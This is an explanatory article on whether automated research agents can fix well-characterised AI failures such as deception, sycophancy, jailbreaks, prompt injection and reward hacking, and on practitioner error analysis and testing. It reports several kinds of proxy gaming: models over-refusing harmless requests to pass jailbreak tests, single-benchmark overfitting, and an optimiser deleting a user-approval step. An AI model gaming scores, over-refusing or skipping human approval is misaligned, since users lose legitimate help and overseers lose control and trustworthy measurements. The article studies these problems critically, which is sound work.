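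In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This comparison is biased in the agent's favour because the agent had been optimising for the same audit.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

To see whether people could do better, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

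The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers submitted a written proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' winning entry was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so the optimiser's curse inflates its score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Their second comparison is more informative. They compared 30 new runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas gave no advantage. For jailbreaks, they also gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. These teams explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead. This fits Prolific's experience that a prompt with no expert knowledge was enough to get a stalled loop making progress again. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*,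 an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also found that agents outperformed human researchers, in that case at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

The agents still depended on human ideas, because every run began with the published literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. In runs without internet access, removing the literature review cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, but each condition had only one run, so the difference may be due to chance. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method used the same core technique of training a model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The experiment therefore suggests that a new idea from an expert adds little once the agents have read the published research.

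### What people had already decided

People chose the ten failures and the benchmarks that measured them. Before including a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the reference labels were correct and that the responses showed the target behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the test. They also required each benchmark to differ from the other benchmarks for the same failure and to run in about half an hour.

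A sample of 25 can easily miss rare faults. If 2% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, the sample has only a 40% chance of including one of them.

Choosing the hidden benchmarks required more understanding of the failures. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction are both forms of deception, but a fix for one may not help with the other. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism in a new setting.

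The agents received much of this knowledge in a briefing. The hallucination briefing defined the failure, listed the model's current score on each benchmark and included hints on how to improve it. It also included a warning that refusing, hedging or rejecting every claim would not raise the score. The briefing therefore contained most of an account of failures, covering what goes wrong and how often. It contained little about how much harm each kind of error does, and the geometric mean gives every benchmark equal weight.

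Anthropic's alignment blog published the same study under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title is more accurate because it limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The study shows that agents can fix failures that people have already described and learned to measure, but it doesn't test whether agents could have picked or described those failures themselves.

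Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast new failures from those of earlier models, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into an evaluation. For the second proposal, a person or a model must still notice the first examples.

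### Optimising a single benchmark

The choice of benchmarks mattered. In an appendix to the study, Chen and colleagues describe giving one team a single prompt-injection benchmark to optimise instead of the full set. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark. On a third, it made the model worse and widened the gap by 11.9%.

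They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, with each team optimising a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When they tested each team's winner on three measures it had not optimised, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams, so the searches mostly raised only the score being optimised.

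A jailbreak benchmark used alone also rewards a model for refusing everything. Chen and colleagues expected this, so they rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%. On another, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Some rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%. Without this check, the highest-scoring model would probably have been of little use.

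Deciding how much refusal is too much is a separate problem. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, twelve agents optimised ten safety measures together. The best submission to pass every check scored 21.6. The best overall scored 48.0 and was safer on nine of the ten measures, but it failed the refusal check. Its average rating for excessive refusal was 1.87 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, against a limit of 1.02, so it was far from refusing everything. Some developers might well have preferred it. The safety measures don't show which submission is better, and Chen and colleagues made that choice in advance by allowing no significant increase in excessive refusal over the untrained model.

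### Damage that the capability check allowed

The methods that passed still lowered some capability scores. The capability check included 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify. Chen and colleagues report that IFEval scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12.0 percentage points in five of them. The model trained against reward hacking also lost 10 points on a test of school mathematics.

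These models passed the check because a method failed only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. With 200 prompts, that requires a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points. An ordinary test of the difference between two scores would require only about 8 or 9, so all five of the larger falls would probably have been statistically significant. Chen and colleagues say their check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

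The result is better behaviour on the measured failures but worse instruction-following. As with OpenAI's sycophantic update, people had foreseen this kind of failure. Here they had a test for it, but the test was too coarse.

The later part of a search may also have achieved less than the benchmark scores implied. For deception, Chen and colleagues ran a Petri audit on methods from different points on the leaderboard. The untrained model scored 7.5, where lower is better. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model, although its benchmark score had improved slightly. A method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the winner scored slightly better than the middle method, 2.1 against 2.5. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether this is typical.

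### An agent that builds the benchmark

If people mainly contribute the evaluation, it matters whether an agent can build that too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta's FAIR research group, tested this in October with a system called AutoBenchmark. An agent running on Muse Spark 1.1 had ten rounds to build a benchmark for AI research agents. After each round, other models attempted the tasks, and the builder tried to make their scores as low as possible. Impossible or broken tasks would also produce low scores, so LLM judges checked every version for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, and gave an overall verdict. A version that failed any of these checks or the overall verdict couldn't be used as the basis for the next.

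Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave at the start. The table shows the results for Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether a model can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 played no part in building the benchmark.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
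| None (the agent chose the subject) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The one-sentence brief barely changed the scores of Muse Glimmer and Nemotron, while the detailed direction roughly halved the scores of Muse Spark and Nemotron. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, a one-sentence brief lowered scores by up to 13.8 points. Detailed direction again lowered scores more, although Opus 5 still scored 84.4.

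The comparison with no direction is weak because the unaided agent built a benchmark on a different subject, and Li and colleagues ran it only once. Comparing one sentence of direction with detailed direction is fairer, since the subject is the same. But the detailed condition added instructions and a selection of source material, so it is unclear which mattered more. Through the sources for the benchmark on failed ideas, people had in effect given the agent a large collection of real failures, such as medical practices that later trials had overturned and psychology findings that did not replicate.

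Models found many faults in the benchmarks. In one version, the judges noticed that notes in the supporting files gave away the answers. The models taking the test had scored close to the maximum, but easy tasks would also have produced high scores, so no one could have found the leak from the scores alone. However, the judges were the same model as the builder, so they may have missed faults that a different reader would have seen.

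Detailed direction at the start was not always enough. On a third benchmark, about bugs that quietly spoil a training run, the agent had a full specification but made little progress for five rounds. Li and colleagues then split the run into two branches and gave one of them three further instructions, such as building each task from complete files instead of excerpts. That branch lowered Muse Spark's score to 64.2, compared with 88.1 in the branch without the instructions. The useful direction came from someone who had seen where the search was stuck, which counts against the strong claim that a person must supply the account before the start.

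Li and colleagues expect models to need less direction as they improve, and Muse Spark 1.1 is no longer Meta's strongest model. They think deciding which problems are worth measuring is harder to delegate.

### Lists of failures written by models

Other researchers have automated the description of failures. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, introduced a method (ETGPO) that studies a model's errors before changing its prompt:

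1. Run the original prompt five times on a set of problems with known answers, and keep the traces that end in a wrong answer.
2. Have a stronger model find the earliest mistake in each trace and sort the mistakes into named categories.
3. Drop categories that appear in only one problem, and keep the ten that account for the most failures.
4. Have the stronger model write advice on avoiding each kind of mistake, with examples, and add it to the prompt.

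This is in effect Husain and Shankar's advice, with a model doing the reading. Singh and colleagues compared the method with GEPA and another optimiser, MIPROv2, on six benchmarks of mathematics, question answering and logic. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| MIPROv2 | 67.2% | 77.2% |
| GEPA | 67.7% | 75.9% |
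| ETGPO | 69.1% | 77.5% |

ETGPO also used about a third as many tokens (units of text) as GEPA, because it didn't test a long series of candidate prompts. Its lead in accuracy is small, and Singh and colleagues ran each optimiser only once per benchmark, so another run might have changed the ranking.

The list of categories contributed only part of the gain. When Singh and colleagues gave the stronger model ten raw failed traces instead of the list, average accuracy on two benchmarks fell by 1.4 points. Shortening the advice to a sentence or two per category lowered it by 2.2 points. This modestly supports the weak claim, because organising the failures helped, but detailed advice on avoiding them helped more.

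*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to AI agents. On all five benchmarks tested, a search given a model-written list of failures did better than one given ordinary written criticism. On the largest benchmark, with 655 held-out mathematics problems, the system produced using the model-written list scored 91.9%, and the one produced using written criticism scored 87.9%. A general list that researchers had compiled by hand gave 89.5%, a difference from the model-written list that could be due to chance.

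Cemri and colleagues also compared the categories with expert judgement. Four software engineers had previously labelled the errors in 117 traces. A panel of language models labelled the same traces twice, once with the data set's hand-made categories and once with categories that a model had written. Agreement with the engineers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.52 with the hand-made categories and 0.68 with the model-written ones. This is the best evidence against the idea that only a person can describe how a system fails, although it concerns broad areas of failure, and agreement on finer categories is a harder test.

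People still work out how the system fails in some projects. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts read complete traces until they found no new kinds of failure. An automated judge then extended the failure labels to 800 runs.

### The answers behind the lists

ETGPO's list of failures depends on knowing which answers were wrong. Singh and colleagues built their prompts using 640 problems with reference answers across the six benchmarks. They used these answers to determine which traces counted as failures, and also gave them to the stronger model when it diagnosed each mistake. If a reference answer is wrong, the method will treat correct reasoning as an error and produce advice against it, much as Wahi's optimiser deleted the tax rules. The list also omits bad reasoning that led to a correct answer.

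The furniture shop has no such answers. Somebody would have to read the hundred stored conversations and mark which ones ended badly. If the shop used its politeness judge to mark them instead, the method might well produce a category called "tells the customer to wait", along with advice for the bot to avoid doing so.

Failure counts also don't measure severity. If only one of the hundred conversations concerned an injury, ETGPO would drop a mistake that appeared only in that conversation. Ignoring severity makes sense for competition mathematics, where every wrong answer counts equally, but not for a shop.

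Cemri and colleagues accept a list of failure categories once several language models apply it consistently, but they note that this does not show the categories are correct. Their searches also relied on a separate evaluator to decide which systems were better.

Models seem to be weaker at deciding what counts as good. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 1,147 pairs of responses for which people's preferences were known, many of them chosen because the worse response looked more impressive. Language models judged each pair using either criteria they had written themselves or criteria written by people. They picked the preferred response about 27 percentage points more often with the human criteria.

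The annotators wrote their criteria from the user's request, without seeing either response. The criteria therefore described what the request required, including things it left unsaid, rather than failures the annotators had observed. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs places to rest. The size of the gap partly reflects the choice of difficult pairs, and human criteria have an advantage when human preferences define the right answer. That advantage is still relevant, because a product for people has to meet people's preferences. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) is a later attempt to narrow the gap.

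### Ideas, descriptions and standards

The strong claim conflates three things a person might supply: ideas for fixing a system, a description of how it fails, and the standard for what counts as a failure.

Of the things a person might supply, ideas for fixes are the easiest to do without, at least where agents can read relevant literature. The furniture shop's tool dropped the handover line because of its score, not because of a shortage of ideas.

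Models can also write the descriptions of failures. Neither ETGPO nor Cemri and colleagues' method needed a person to write the list. A model might overlook rare cases, and a person who knows the business could direct it to the right ones. The selected sources in AutoBenchmark probably served this purpose.

By contrast, people supplied the standard in all of these studies, through reference answers, benchmark labels or a limit on refusals. A model can report that 50 customers waited an hour for a member of staff, but whether that is a failure or good service to people with difficult problems depends on what the shop wants. Some of the standard may already exist in consumer law or a refund policy.

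Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when people have to judge research they can't fully check, optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. A reviewer's approval is then another proxy evaluation, with its own specification gaps.

Criteria drift can also prevent people from stating their standard in advance. The shop's managers may not know how long a wait is acceptable until they have read conversations in which customers waited. A model could find and describe those conversations, but the managers would still have to read them to decide.

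## How practitioners find failures and turn them into tests

The furniture shop's managers may read some conversations and decide that an hour's wait is too long, but nothing changes until somebody turns that decision into a test that the search has to pass. Husain and Shankar teach error analysis as the way to get from reading conversations to writing tests. They adapted it from qualitative research, in which people read interviews, make notes and sort the notes into themes.

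### Error analysis step by step

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, give instructions that they last revised in September 2026. In outline:

1. Collect about 100 varied traces. An agent can group the stored traces by content and pick some from each group.
2. Have somebody who knows the business read at least 30 of them and write a free-form note on whatever went wrong.
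3. Sort the notes into named kinds of failure and count each kind.
4. Let an agent search the remaining traces for similar cases, and accept or reject each one it suggests.
5. Stop when new traces neither reveal new kinds of failure nor change the existing ones.

The notes should cover anything that makes the product less useful, even if the model is not to blame. Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals* gives the example of a support agent that tells a customer an order has shipped but has no way to fetch a tracking link. The reader should note that the link is missing and leave the cause for later, because diagnosing every problem immediately slows the reading.

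Husain and Shankar also suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each trace, since an early mistake often causes the later ones. This would work badly for the furniture shop because handovers come near the end of a conversation. If the bot asked twice for an order number and then failed to hand over a disputed charge, the reader would record only the repeated question. They allow readers to tag every independent failure instead, which is better when late failures do the most harm.

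In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) repeat their rule that a person should read the first 30 traces without an agent's suggestions. They cite no experiment for the rule or the number, so both are best treated as advice from experience. Cemri and colleagues found that models can write usable lists of failures unaided, but nobody seems to have tested, on the same traces, whether it is better for a person to read them before or after seeing a model's suggestions.

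Software now does much of the clerical work. A language model can propose the groups in step 3 for a person to check. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes Error Discovery, a tool that updates the list of failures while a person annotates. Whenever the person describes a new pattern, the tool rechecks the earlier traces for it. It also uses the notes so far to choose what the person should read next.

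### Why people change their standards as they read

Because of criteria drift, Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed list of criteria before reading. Their main evidence is a study that Shankar led, so it isn't independent.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build checks for a language model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or organisations from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. The practitioners used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria, collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades on individual outputs, and then chose the checks that best matched those grades. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud.

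Five of the nine participants changed their standards. They wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, both wanted to require this of only most of the names. Others discovered they had never decided whether "#Nike" in a tweet should count as a mention of Nike. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

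Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. They compare this to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes pupils make. They doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because the changes depended on what the model produced, but their 40-minute sessions were too short to test this. The participants had responded to a Twitter post about validating evaluators, so they may have been unusually willing to question their own standards.

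A reviewer who relaxes "every" to "most" may be correcting an unreasonable rule or getting used to mediocre work. The study doesn't distinguish the two, and the difference matters for anyone who reads outputs after a search has run. Someone at the furniture shop who read a hundred friendly non-answers might start to see them as normal.

Later work confirms that standards change and adds to this worry. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten lay people and five language models to write criteria for answers in those fields. Each wrote criteria after reading only the request, then added to or revised them after reading three answers. People often added criteria in response to errors. For instance, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. The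 models' new criteria mostly described what the answers already contained.

But the experts' attention also moved towards whatever the answers contained. Before seeing any answers, each dietitian wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions and none about whether the answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, each added or revised an average of 0.6 criteria about follow-up questions and 4.2 about ease of understanding. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete answers may narrow people's focus, and they recommend that experts write down professional requirements before reading any. This is in tension with Husain and Shankar's advice, but a dietitian can combine the two by listing the requirements, putting the list away, taking open notes while reading the answers, and then comparing the notes with the list.

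To measure how consistent people's judgments are, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be distinguishable from noise. Between the two rounds, the team tuned a system on the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged idea's rating had risen by 0.44, so the higher scores don't show that the ideas had improved. The rise of 0.44 could be due to chance, so the study is better evidence that single ratings are noisy than that standards drift in one direction. The relative importance that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not detectably change.

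People sometimes revise a judgement because they have learned how things turned out. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated a language model's answers and rated them again about 44 hours later. Some changed their ratings after trying the advice, such as a recipe, because they had learned things that more careful reading on the first day could not have told them, such as how the dish tasted.

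### Predicting failures from the design

Engineers often list possible failures before any occur. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a product or process part by part and asks how each part could fail and what would follow. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the consequences are), occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to catch in time). The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals first with the failures that have the highest numbers. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign* (2026) applies the method to a hospital's handling of tissue samples during surgery, from the request to the sample's arrival in the laboratory.

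Critics object mainly to multiplying the ratings, because they are ranks. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains that a rank of 4 is worse than a rank of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the shop rates an out-of-date delivery price 4 for severity and 5 for occurrence, an ignored injury report 9 for severity and 2 for occurrence, and both 5 for detection. The wrong price then scores 100 and the ignored report 90. But if a wrong price costs £20 and affects 3% of conversations, while an ignored report costs £5,000 and affects 0.1%, the wrong price ranks higher even though its expected cost per conversation is 60p, compared with £5 for the ignored report.

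*Fuzzy Risk Evaluation in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* lists further objections, including that the product weights all three ratings equally and that different risks can have the same product. A catastrophic but rare failure (10 × 2 × 5) gets the same 100 as a trivial but constant one (2 × 10 × 5). A team can avoid these problems by keeping the three ratings side by side.

The detection rating is still worth borrowing, because a plain count of failures doesn't show how hard each one is to notice. Someone will probably notice a failure that lowers the score, but one that raises it, as lost handovers do at the furniture shop, should get the worst possible detection rating.

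Practitioners can also predict failures that have not happened yet. Under the shop's original prompt, nine of the ten hard conversations ended well. If all ten had, an error analysis would not have listed handovers, even though losing them was the worst thing the search could do. Someone who went through the prompt line by line, asking what would happen if each line were removed, would have found the danger in minutes.

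People can predict far more failures than ever occur. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar suggest triggering an error at least once before building a test for it. The shop could delete the handover line, replay the ten hard conversations and build the test only if the bot fails as predicted.

### Tests designed to make the system fail

Most stored conversations are easy, so a sample of them makes an easy test. An adversarial test instead targets a suspected weakness. One simple form is the minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one detail that should change the result. For example, a bot should hand over the conversation when a customer writes "You charged me twice for my sofa", but not when they write "You emailed me twice about my sofa". A bot that relies on the word "twice" will treat both messages the same way and get one wrong.

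Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this idea into a method called CheckList, for programs that process language. The tester lists the abilities the task requires, such as handling negation or coping with typing errors, and tries to write three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test is a simple input with a known answer, such as a plain complaint about a double charge.
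- An invariance test changes something that should make no difference. If the customer's name or a spelling mistake alters the decision to hand over, the bot fails.
- A directional test changes something that should move the result a particular way. Adding "this is the third time I've asked" should make a handover more likely, never less.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so they need no reference answers, which the furniture shop doesn't have.

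CheckList exposed failures that ordinary test sets had missed. Two research models correctly classified the sentiment of more than 91% of benchmark sentences containing a negation. On sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", one was wrong 74% of the time and the other 30%. Commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the time when the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Microsoft's team had already tested its product extensively and had years of customer complaints to draw on, but in a five-hour session with CheckList the team still found many bugs it hadn't known about.

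In a further experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing a program that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given a short list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those given the list and a tool for generating examples found 6.2. The list was general, and the people who wrote it had never seen the testers' results. Each group had only six people, but the result supports the engineers' habit of making a list beforehand.

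These models are long out of date, and a current language model would probably pass most of the individual tests. Racharak et al. (2025) adapt CheckList's wording changes to language models in *Test It Before You Trust It*, reasoning that such tests can reveal weaknesses that accuracy figures miss.

People or other models can also write tests by attacking the current system until it fails, as the agent in AutoBenchmark did. Such tests are good at finding faults but misleading as a measure of progress. Suppose a bot fails one message in ten at random, and the shop collects 50 messages that it got wrong. If the shop reruns the same bot on them, it will pass about 45. Even a new prompt that was no better would look like a large improvement, so the collection also needs messages that the current prompt handles well.

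For a team about to run a search, the most useful adversarial test targets the score. The team works out the easiest way to get a high score without doing the task, then tries it. At the furniture shop, this might be a program that sends every customer the same fifty-word thank-you note with a link to the returns page. The note earns eight points each time under the shop's scoring. If the real bot averages eight on easy conversations and five on hard ones, its overall score is 7.7, so the useless program scores higher. The shop could have found out in an hour that its score was unfit for a search.

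A bot could pass a new test for missing handovers by handing over every conversation. Similarly, some of Chen and colleagues' models did well on jailbreak tests by refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The general remedy is to include cases where the shortcut is wrong. For example, to test whether a model admits ignorance, Husain and Shankar recommend a roughly equal mix of questions that it can and can't answer.

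### A hundred conversations from the furniture shop

In the invented example, an employee next reads all hundred stored conversations, as handled under the original prompt, and produces this table. The middle columns correspond to occurrence and severity, and the last to detection.

| Failure | Conversations | Harm | Effect on the old score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for an order number the customer has already given | 7 | Slight | Lowers it a little, through length |
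| Buries the answer in a long reply, and the customer gives up | 6 | Moderate | Lowers it |
| Quotes last year's delivery price | 3 | Moderate | None |
| Promises a returns label that nobody has sent | 1 | Serious | None |
| Fails to hand over a disputed charge | 1 | Serious | Raises it |

The seven customers who had to repeat an order number still got their problems solved, but the other 11 did not. Sorting by frequency alone would put the two most serious failures last.

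Husain and Shankar advise teams to fix obvious gaps in the prompt before writing tests, so the employee starts by editing the prompt for two of these failures. The first edit corrects the delivery price. The second rewords the handover instruction, because the missed handover involved a customer who wrote "you've taken the money twice" without using the word "charge".

Each failure then becomes a test that every case either passes or fails. Husain and Shankar prefer pass or fail to scores out of five or ten, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose the middle when unsure. Code can check four of the failures by looking for a transfer, a price, a sent label or an order number in the trace. The fifth needs an LLM judge, which is asked only whether the first two sentences answer the customer or explain what will happen next. For the handover test, the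 employee pairs each of the ten hard conversations with a nearly identical one that doesn't call for a handover.

The shop now runs its prompt optimiser on the corrected prompt, still using the old score. The optimiser drops the handover line again because this raises the score from 7.7 to 8.0. The new tests give a different result.

| Test | Cases | Corrected prompt passes | Optimised prompt passes |
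|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over when the rules require it, and only then | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| Quotes the current delivery price | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Promises only labels that the system has sent | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Doesn't ask for an order number it already has | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Answers in the first two sentences | 90 | 84 | 89 |
| Total | 177 | 167 | 167 |

The optimised prompt passes all ten twins but hands over only one of the ten customers who need a handover. Its shorter replies gain as many passes on other tests as it loses on handovers, so the two prompts would have the same combined pass rate. The shop rejects the new prompt only because it decided beforehand that no version may fail the handover test. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar suggest reporting the checks that should stop a release separately from those a team can tolerate failing. The shop can still copy the optimiser's shorter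 wording into the corrected prompt and test the result.

### Langfuse's search on its own product

Langfuse's *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* describes a real case from March 2026 much like this one, an attempt to improve a page of instructions that tells a coding agent how to move a customer's prompts into Langfuse's system. Langfuse sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that evaluation matters. The score gave 50% of the weight to correctness, 30% to the share of prompts moved and 20% to finishing in few steps. The optimisation loop tried 14 changes on six sample programs, and the score rose from 0.35 to 0.824.

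Some of the changes were good. The agent had kept writing variables with single curly brackets, but Langfuse requires double ones. Adding a prominent warning about this helped. An instruction to list every prompt before editing anything made the agent much more reliable on a program with 12 prompts across nine files.

The largest gain came from deleting the step in which the agent shows its plan to the user and waits for approval. Nobody was there to approve the plan during the tests, so on three of the sample programs the agent had never stopped planning and had scored zero for correctness. Real customers probably want to see the plan before an agent rewrites their code. The loop also removed the instructions for two features that none of the six programs used. It let the agent skip the current documentation too, which saved steps but will cause errors when the software changes.

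Langfuse found these problems by reading every change after the search, then kept the useful changes and discarded the rest. It would use autoresearch again. This fits the weak claim, since somebody examined the results, but counts against the strong one, since the reading didn't have to come before the search. Reading first would have taken little effort, though, because a single trace from one of the programs that scored zero would have shown an agent waiting for a person who wasn't there.

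### Cost and reviewer bias

Husain and Shankar report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. Reading is a small part of this for the shop, since a hundred conversations at two minutes each take a little over three hours. LLM judges take more work, because Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure. Five judges would need between 500 and 1,000 labels, which is a good reason for the shop to use code for four of its tests. They also suggest reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks. For a small product, they describe a lighter minimum of half an hour reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change.

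They also recommend that most companies let one expert decide what counts as good, which avoids long disputes but builds that person's blind spots into every test. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, experts focused on whether the content was correct, while lay people cared more about whether they could follow it, so either group alone would have missed problems. A second person can label a sample independently before the two compare notes. Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items, which the shop could easily do by adding ten early conversations again at the end. If the employee now passes conversations that they failed on the first day, either their standard has changed or their original judgement wasn't firm.

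### Failures too rare for the sample

If a failure affects a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* randomly chosen traces is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| How common the failure is | 30 traces | 100 traces | 300 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 79% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 26% |

A team that reads 100 traces therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a failure that affects 1% of its customers. Stopping when nothing new turns up doesn't help much, because a run of uneventful traces can easily miss rare failures. Good–Turing, a standard statistical method, estimates the chance that the next trace shows an unseen kind of failure as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of traces. The shop saw two kinds once each in 100 conversations, so about 2% of future conversations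 may fail in ways that aren't in its table. This estimate is very rough because it's based on only two kinds.

Choosing traces deliberately improves the odds of seeing a failure. Suppose a failure affects 1% of customers, and 80% of those affected write in again within a day, compared with 5% of all customers. Then 16% of the repeat contacts involve the failure, and reading 20 of them gives a 97% chance of seeing it. Husain and Shankar recommend choosing traces by signals of this kind, such as retries or unusual length, but also including some random traces in every batch, because a signal helps find only the failures that occur with it.

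An automated judge can check every conversation, but when failures are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real failures it catches. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a failure, and the judge catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of good conversations. In every thousand conversations, it would flag about nine real failures and 50 good conversations.

For the rarest failures, somebody has to write the test case. Husain and Shankar suggest listing the ways requests vary, such as the type of issue, the customer's mood and whether the customer has written before. The team writes about 20 combinations by hand, and a model then produces more and turns each into a message. Invented messages can't show how common a failure is, and they may miss details that real customers would include. But a shop can write a message reporting an injury from a collapsing chair in a minute. If one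 customer in 5,000 reports such an injury, the shop would have to read about 15,000 conversations to be 95% sure of finding a real report.

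## Held-out checks, acceptance gates and monitoring

The shop's new tests caught the missing handovers because somebody had already thought to test for them. A search may exploit a case or a scoring rule that nobody suspects, so teams also need checks that don't depend on anticipating the failure. A *held-out check* is a test on cases or measures kept out of both the search and the choice among candidates.

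### New cases and new scoring rules

Suppose the shop sets aside 1,000 conversations and uses its old score to evaluate the optimised prompt on them. This check would catch a prompt that did well only because it suited the original hundred conversations, but not the prompt without the handover line, because the score penalises handovers in new conversations too. That prompt would keep its lead, and the larger sample would make the shop more confident in a misleading gain.

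Testing on new cases reveals memorised answers and scores that were high by chance. The team has to score the outputs in some other way to find a fault in the scoring rule.

In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose training data for small language models over five rounds. After each round, the agent saw its model's results in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. The researchers scored the models on hidden tests only after the run ended. In every subject except code, the hidden tests were different questions from the same benchmark, which would expose memorised questions but not a weakness in the benchmark itself. For code they used a separate benchmark, which is a somewhat stronger check, although both benchmarks involve writing short programs.

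Some doctors use software that drafts a clinical note from a recording of the consultation, and a second language model may then check the note against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. They used the optimiser GEPA to rewrite a judge's prompt. With the winning prompt, the judge raised false alarms on 9.1% of clean notes from the development set and 21.9% of clean notes the optimiser had never seen.

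The development figure comes from 2 of 22 notes, while the later one comes from 49 of 224 judgements (two for each of 112 notes). Even if the true rate were 21.9% throughout, a sample of 22 would show two or fewer false alarms about one time in nine. The optimiser also had 21 candidates in its pool, which makes it more likely that the winner scored well by chance. So the prompt may not have memorised anything. Either way, anyone relying on the development figure would have expected less than half the false-alarm rate that the judge later produced.

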